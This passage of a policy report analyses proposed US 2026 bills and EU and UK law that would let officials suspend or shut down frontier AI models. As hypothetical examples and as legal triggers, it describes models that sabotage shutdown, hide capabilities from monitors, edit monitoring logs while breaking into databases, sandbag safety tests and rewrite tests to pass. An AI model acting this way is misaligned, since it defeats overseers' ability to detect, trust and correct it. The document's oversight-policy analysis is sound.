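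Carter submitted another plan in June 1980. Opponents tried to force a vote on disapproving it and lost by 205 to 209, so the power came into existence more than four years after Congress had asked for a plan. Energy Department officials expected to spend about another year preparing before they could start rationing at 90 days' notice. They had to work out how to send ration cheques to the owners of every registered vehicle, and state records were so poor that millions of drivers would have received nothing.

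No president ever used the plan. The government had printed ration coupons in 1974, and it destroyed them in 1984, according to Dusty Old Thing's *On The Brink of A Gas Crisis in 1974*.

By then President Reagan had also blocked a new power to allocate oil. The Senate passed the Standby Petroleum Allocation Act by 86 votes to 7 on 2 March 1982, and Reagan vetoed it on 20 March. In his veto message (Reagan Library, 1982), he argued that he already had ample powers and that price controls had caused the gasoline lines of the 1970s. He also thought a standby power could do harm even if nobody used it, because companies that expected the government to share out oil in a shortage would store less of their own. Four days later the Senate voted 58 to 36 to override the veto, five votes short of two-thirds.

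Reagan's argument has held up fairly well. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, oil prices roughly doubled and American drivers paid more, but they did not queue for gasoline. By then the government also had a large oil reserve, which it could sell without ordering anyone to do anything.

*Public Law 97-229*, which Congress enacted in August 1982, declares that the government has a responsibility to prepare before a shortage begins. It required the president to report which powers he already had for an oil emergency, and the Justice Department sent Congress a memorandum that November. Officials today could list their existing powers for an AI emergency without any new law.

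### What an unused power is worth

A rough calculation shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. Let *p* be the chance of a crisis in any year and *h* the harm that each month of delay causes. Let *D0* be the number of months officials need to act without the power, and *D1* the number they need with it. Keeping the power is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* × (*D0* − *D1*) > the yearly cost of keeping it.

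The cost of a standby power includes staff, paperwork and the harm from misuse. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year, a month of delay costs $10 billion, and the power cuts the delay from six months to one. The expected benefit is then 0.05 × $10 billion × 5, or $2.5 billion a year. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has good estimates for AI.

Now suppose that officials misuse the power once in ten years on average. If each misuse does $10 billion of damage, for example by keeping useful models off the market, it costs $1 billion a year. If each does $30 billion of damage, it costs $3 billion a year. Leaving out administrative costs, the result depends heavily on both the chance of a crisis and the cost of misuse:

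| Yearly chance of a crisis | Yearly benefit | Net value if misuse costs $1 billion a year | Net value if misuse costs $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | +$1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | +$4 billion | +$2 billion |

The power is worth keeping if the yearly chance of a crisis is above 2 percent with the lower misuse cost, or above 6 percent with the higher one. Two people who agree on the legal history could still reach opposite conclusions because one trusts the government less or thinks a crisis is less likely.

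The delays matter as much. If Congress would pass a law in a month and a half, as it did after September 2001, the power saves only half a month and is worth $250 million a year. If Congress would take 22 months, as it did with Dodd-Frank, the power is worth $10.5 billion a year. Gasoline rationing shows that *D1*, the delay when the power already exists, can be long too. A power that needs more than a year of preparation may save no time, so most of the value comes from having staff, definitions and data ready.

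The formula also treats every month of delay as equally harmful, which is doubtful for AI. A model that spreads to other companies' computers might do most of its damage in the first week, and a power that takes a month to use would then help little more than one that takes six. And *h* should count only the harm that the power could prevent, which for a reporting rule might be a small part of the total.

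The harm from a standby power depends on how much misuse it adds, because officials without a specific statute may misuse a general one, as critics say Commerce did with its letter to Anthropic. A narrow statute that courts could enforce might reduce misuse, provided it replaced the general power instead of adding to it. Nixon's freeze and the unused rationing plan are too few cases to show how often either outcome occurs.

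Lawmakers can reduce misuse of a standby power by making its trigger stricter, but this also makes the power less likely to be available when needed. Congress allowed the president to ration gasoline only if American supplies fell by 20 percent. Neither oil shock of the 1970s cut supplies that much, so the president could not have rationed gasoline during either one under this rule.

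## Standby authority proposed for AI

Members of Congress who want emergency powers over AI have to decide, as Congress did with gasoline, how bad things must get before officials may act. In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Five proposals from the second half of 2026 would let the government stop a frontier model, under very different conditions.

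### Five proposals, none of them law

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in late July. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Lieu cites the summer's break-ins by AI models as the reason to pass the bill quickly.

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That version would have overridden state safety laws for large developers. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte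 is not formally a sponsor, though he and Trahan are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). That week Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

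| Proposal | Who decides | What must be true | What the government could do | State safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A serious incident has already happened | Slow, suspend or shut down the model | Stay in force |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | The model poses a present or impending risk of mass harm | Suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use | No new state duties in three areas; the revised bill leaves stronger laws alone |
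| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Refuse approval | Stronger laws stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Halt it or block its release | Stronger laws stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the government's request | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Block the model | Some lose their force |

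None of the five was law on 4 December. In September LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The MONITOR Act was one day old, and nobody had formally introduced the SAFE AI Act. Like the CLARITY Act, any that do not pass by early January will have to start again.

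### The Kill Switch Act: an order after an incident

The Kill Switch Act would cover companies that sell online access to an AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million of computing power to develop it. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, shut it down, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts.

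This advance duty could matter as much as the emergency power, because in June Anthropic had no way to cut off only some of its users. Officials writing the Kill Switch rule would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. They would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure as well. A power company that relied on a suspended model might then have a fallback.

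Supporters also expect commercial benefits. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He thinks developers who can shut down their agents will be able to release them sooner and sell them for riskier work.

The emergency power belongs to the homeland security secretary, who would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of event count:

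- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

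The bill sets no standard of proof for this determination. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but it has no end date. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

### The FRONTIER Act: an order before the harm

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" before any harm occurs, even while the developer is still building it or using it only internally. Export law does not clearly allow restrictions at those stages.

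A catastrophic risk, in this text, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evading the control of its developer or user.

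The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it seems. The drafters defined an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending, so it would cover a danger that exists today even if nobody expected the disaster for two years. A company would argue that "imminent" must impose some limit of its own, and judges might agree.

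The secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger required immediate action. A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis. It would last 90 days and could continue only if the secretary made a new finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to lift either order once the risk had passed or the developer had met the order's conditions.

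One clause on evidence may unintentionally discourage the Commerce Department from publishing its methods for judging the relevant danger. The secretary must apply any published methods in a technical assessment before making the finding, but needs no assessment if the department has published none. A department that wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish its methods, although developers need them to know what will get a model suspended.

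Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum. Anyone who wilfully violated one could also go to prison for up to ten years. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so it could in theory pay either daily fine and carry on. Its executives would probably take the threat of prison more seriously than the fines.

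### A hidden capability under each bill

Suppose one of these bills is law, with its rules in force, in March 2027. On Monday 1 March, engineers at a large developer find that a model working for customers has been breaking into protected databases to finish its tasks. The model had not shown this ability in any safety test, and nobody noticed the break-ins because it had edited the logs its monitors read. No one has been hurt. The company reports the incident on Thursday, and the responsible secretary wants the model offline on Friday.

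Under the Kill Switch Act, the company's own report would be almost enough to permit a suspension. Outside a test, the model hid an action and a capability from a monitoring mechanism, which is a covered incident whether or not it endangered anyone. The secretary would only have to consult two colleagues and decide that suspension was proportionate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would probably have to file the same report, because a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can count as a "critical safety incident". But to suspend the model, the commerce secretary would also need reason to think it might contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Officials might argue that a model able to break into databases could also break into a hospital network or a power grid. The company might reply that the model took only the data it needed and had never touched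 such systems. The secretary's preliminary view would decide the question at the provisional stage.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Last day for the company to report | 16 March | 4 March |
| What the secretary needs on 5 March | Proof that the model concealed something | A preliminary view that mass harm is a present or impending risk |
| Company's appeal inside the government | Petition by 7 March; answer due within five days | Hearing request by 15 March; decision due within 30 days |
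| When a court can first review the order | Immediately | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| When the first order ends | No end date | 19 April at the latest |

The FRONTIER Act thus requires more evidence but delays court review for longer. If the developer asked for its hearing on 15 March, the secretary could take until 14 April to decide and issue a final order two days later. The federal trial court in Washington could not consider whether the secretary had followed the statute until that order was issued, and could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The final order would expire on 15 July unless the secretary renewed it.

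Under the Kill Switch Act, the company could petition the secretary, but the petition would not pause the order and would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company would not have to finish that process before suing, so it could go straight to a federal appeals court. The judges would easily find that the incident fits the bill's definition, but they could look harder at whether a complete shutdown was proportionate.

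The result would reverse if the model had never broken into anything but had deliberately done badly in its safety tests. The Kill Switch Act covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so deliberately failing a test might not be covered, although a test is where a model would have most reason to hide an ability. The FRONTIER Act excludes only tests "designed to elicit such behavior". An ordinary test of hacking ability is not designed to elicit deception, so the company would probably have to report the model if its behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

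Anthropic's draft would require officials to gather evidence, file a case and persuade a court before they could block the model. This need not take months, because judges can grant temporary orders within a day or two and can examine secret evidence in private. The requirement would still slow officials down on the first weekend, when they know least, but it would prevent a single official from blocking a company's main product.

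### Stopping one company or setting a rule for all

None of these emergency orders would make the whole industry pause. A Kill Switch order goes to "the covered entity at issue", so the secretary could not use one against a second company whose model had the same hidden ability but had not yet had an incident. A FRONTIER order must name the developer and describe the conduct that creates the risk, although it would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The secretary could in theory send similar orders to every developer on the same day, but each order would need its own evidence and could lead to its own lawsuit.

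This would give little assurance to a company that is willing to stop if its rivals stop. It might be ordered to stop weeks before they are, or a court might lift their orders but not its own.

Licensing comes closer to a uniform rule. Under the MONITOR Act, every advanced model would need approval before release, so the regulator could hold them all to the same standard. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. But requiring approval before release might do little about a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories.

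The SAFE AI Act draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require them to maintain a set level of human oversight, which according to Hashim and colleagues would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the five proposals that would clearly let officials slow every developer at once.

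But that power, like most of the act, would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, officials could begin limiting the pace of development around September 2028. Until then, they could only issue orders against particular models, as under the other bills. Congress could shorten the delay by writing a simple temporary limit into the statute, to apply until CAISI wrote a better one, but a crude limit would cause more harm if it was wrong.

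The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations to examine the models, which raises a further problem of capacity. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license these organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of an earlier blueprint for testing models before release, points out that a testing requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The SAFE AI Act draft would use government evaluators, who would work inside the companies.

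The FRONTIER Act's warning system has a similar weakness. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years have to hire such an organisation. The secretary could issue an emergency order against a smaller developer, but would have to learn of the danger another way. The secretary also does not have to act on a warning.

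### The power Europe already has

The European Union has already enacted the kind of standby authority that Congress is still drafting. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million.

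Europe's trigger is broader than any in the American bills because the Commission can ask for restrictions where "necessary and appropriate", without having to predict a certain number of deaths. It can demand documents and test a model itself, including after a warning from the act's scientific panel. Before asking for a measure, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any promises the provider offers legally binding. Lutnick also obtained promises from Anthropic in June, but the European act includes a procedure for making such promises binding.

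The act's duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later. The Commission therefore could not have used Article 93 against Fable 5 when Washington cut it off in June 2026. The Commission has now had the power for four months, which is too short a time to show how quickly it would act or how courts would treat a recall.

The Commission can remove a model from the EU market of about 450 million people, but this would also fall short of a global pause, because the developer could keep training the model or selling it elsewhere. Article 93 has no separate emergency procedure, so officials who skipped the usual steps to act quickly might have trouble defending that decision in court.

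The United Kingdom has no such statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models with companies' consent and cannot order a company to withdraw one. Another government's order can also end the institute's access to a model, as one did in June.

British ministers have a general standby power that Washington lacks. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 they can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or earlier if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. Ministers could conceivably use this power to make companies in Britain stop running a model, but they preferred other laws even in the pandemic. The power was also written for emergencies such as floods and fuel shortages, and would not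 provide staff who know how to check what a developer has done.

Many governments agree about milder AI regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement about who should be able to turn a model off.

### Keeping a president from misusing the power

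After June, critics feared that a president would use a shutdown power as punishment. In August five Democratic senators criticised the government's "haphazard" responses to new models and its opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). They argued that the government could not go on regulating case by case. One of them, Schiff, introduced his licensing bill four months later.

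Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and would bear the burden of justifying the order. The Commerce Department would publish final orders, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

These protections would have helped Anthropic less than they appear to. Under the July text, a provisional order as short as the June one could have ended before the hearing was over. No court could have decided whether it complied with the statute, because that review was available only after a final order. The department would have published its reasons for lifting the order, but not the order itself. A secretary could therefore hurt a company for several weeks and let the order lapse without court review, unless the company had a constitutional claim, such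 as punishment for its political speech. The secretary could not immediately issue a second provisional order, however, because the bill requires materially different facts for one.

One fix would be to let the trial court review provisional orders within a few days, under a low standard of evidence. Judges already review urgent government actions that way. A frightened judge might defer to the government, but officials would still have to write down their reasons at the start, and later courts could see whether those reasons were honest.

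The FRONTIER Act would also take away other powers. Its emergency section would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors meant this to apply to every federal actor. A president could no longer stretch an old emergency statute to cover a dangerous model, and a developer could sue to block an attempt.

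The clause would work only if officials described their motive honestly. Commerce could cite the risk from foreign military intelligence, as it did in June, instead of catastrophic risk, and the company would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

The clause also has a drawback, because it makes the power exclusive. If a commerce secretary refused to act on a catastrophic danger, no other agency could step in on that ground, even if its own statute would otherwise allow it. The president could replace the secretary, but that would take time in a crisis, and it would not help if the president agreed with the refusal. Congress could avoid this problem by letting a second official act, subject to the same court review, if the secretary failed to answer a warning within, say, three days.

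### Writing the trigger

The Kill Switch Act's triggers are probably too loose. A model that cheats on a programming task by rewriting the tests it must pass is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Under a literal reading of the act, this is a "loss-of-control scenario", and the secretary could respond with an order. Models sometimes do this, so an official who disliked a company could usually find an incident to cite. The main protection is the duty to keep an order proportionate, and judges would have to interpret that duty without earlier cases.

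A better trigger might require both the prohibited behaviour and some evidence that it could cause serious harm outside the company. The concealment in the March example would meet the first condition at once. Officials could meet the second by showing that the model had the skills to attack important systems, without having to show that it was about to do so. Congress could allow an order based on the behaviour alone for the first few days, then require the evidence of harm to extend it.

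The FRONTIER Act's threshold could also be too high, as the 20 percent shortage required for gasoline rationing was. An accident that might injure 40 people and cause $900 million of damage would not qualify. Other laws could still apply, since the exclusive clause covers only catastrophic risks, but officials would again have to search for a statute that fits.

Its definition of a frontier model is also rigid. A model counts only if the developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The new under secretary for AI security could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the most dangerous model of 2028 might fall below the threshold. A threshold that could move in both directions would still spare companies whose models do not threaten catastrophe, as the sponsors wanted. A test based on what a model can do would be more accurate,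 but officials would have to run it before they knew whether the law applied.

One part of the FRONTIER Act's definition suits officials better. It excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", the Act's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. Anthropic pointed to a rival's model in June, but a developer could not use that argument to claim the exclusion. This would stop companies from excusing themselves by pointing to one another, but it would also let officials restrict one model for an ability that several have and leave the rest on sale.

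### Models the orders cannot reach

An order to shut down a model works only if someone can obey it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and no official can switch them off. The Kill Switch Act barely addresses this, because it covers companies that offer access through a hosted service or something similar. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a developer before it published the weights, since an order can cover development and internal use. After publication, the secretary could forbid the developer from distributing more copies but could not recall those already in circulation.

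Standby authority would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company selling to Americans. Commerce could perhaps make the company's American partners stop hosting the model, but it could not stop the company from training the next one in Shenzhen. Europe's act also applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU, and the most powerful models must meet its strictest duties even if they are published for free. Its penalties work best against companies with money or customers in Europe.

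Critics of emergency powers can reasonably conclude that an American order might hold back the safest developers while others carried on. Whether this defeats the order's purpose depends on the danger. If the problem is a fault in one widely used model, shutting that model down removes most of the risk, whatever happens abroad. If the problem is that anyone can now build something dangerous, a national order can at best delay the harm. Even then, the order could help the government negotiate with another country by showing that it can stop its own companies. But the government would also need a way to check what the other country's companies were doing, and none of the five proposals provides one.

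### When the power should end

An emergency order and the statute that authorizes it can both outlast the emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must justify an order again every 90 days, and a developer can ask for the order to end and get an answer within 14 days. The Kill Switch Act has no such limits, so a company that missed the 60-day deadline to sue would depend on the secretary to lift the order.

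Congress could instead put an expiry date on the power, as it did with the Defense Production Act. Members would then have to reconsider it, but it could lapse by accident, as that act did in 2025. A permanent statute under which each order expires would avoid this problem. To address concerns that the power itself will grow, Congress could require a review every few years and let the power continue unless both houses voted to end it. The president could veto such a vote, so the review would protect critics less than it seems to.

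The bar on state laws needs the same attention, because it could outlive the federal rules meant to replace those laws. Section 9 of the July FRONTIER text would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The sponsors aimed it at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It has no clause to lift the bar if a court struck down the federal duties, for example on free speech grounds. Judges might decide that Congress would not have wanted the bar without the duties, but if they did not, developers would face neither set of rules. A sentence making the bar apply only while the federal duties are in force would prevent that. The revised bill avoids much of the problem by leaving stronger state laws in place, though it may need Republican votes that the old clause was meant to win.
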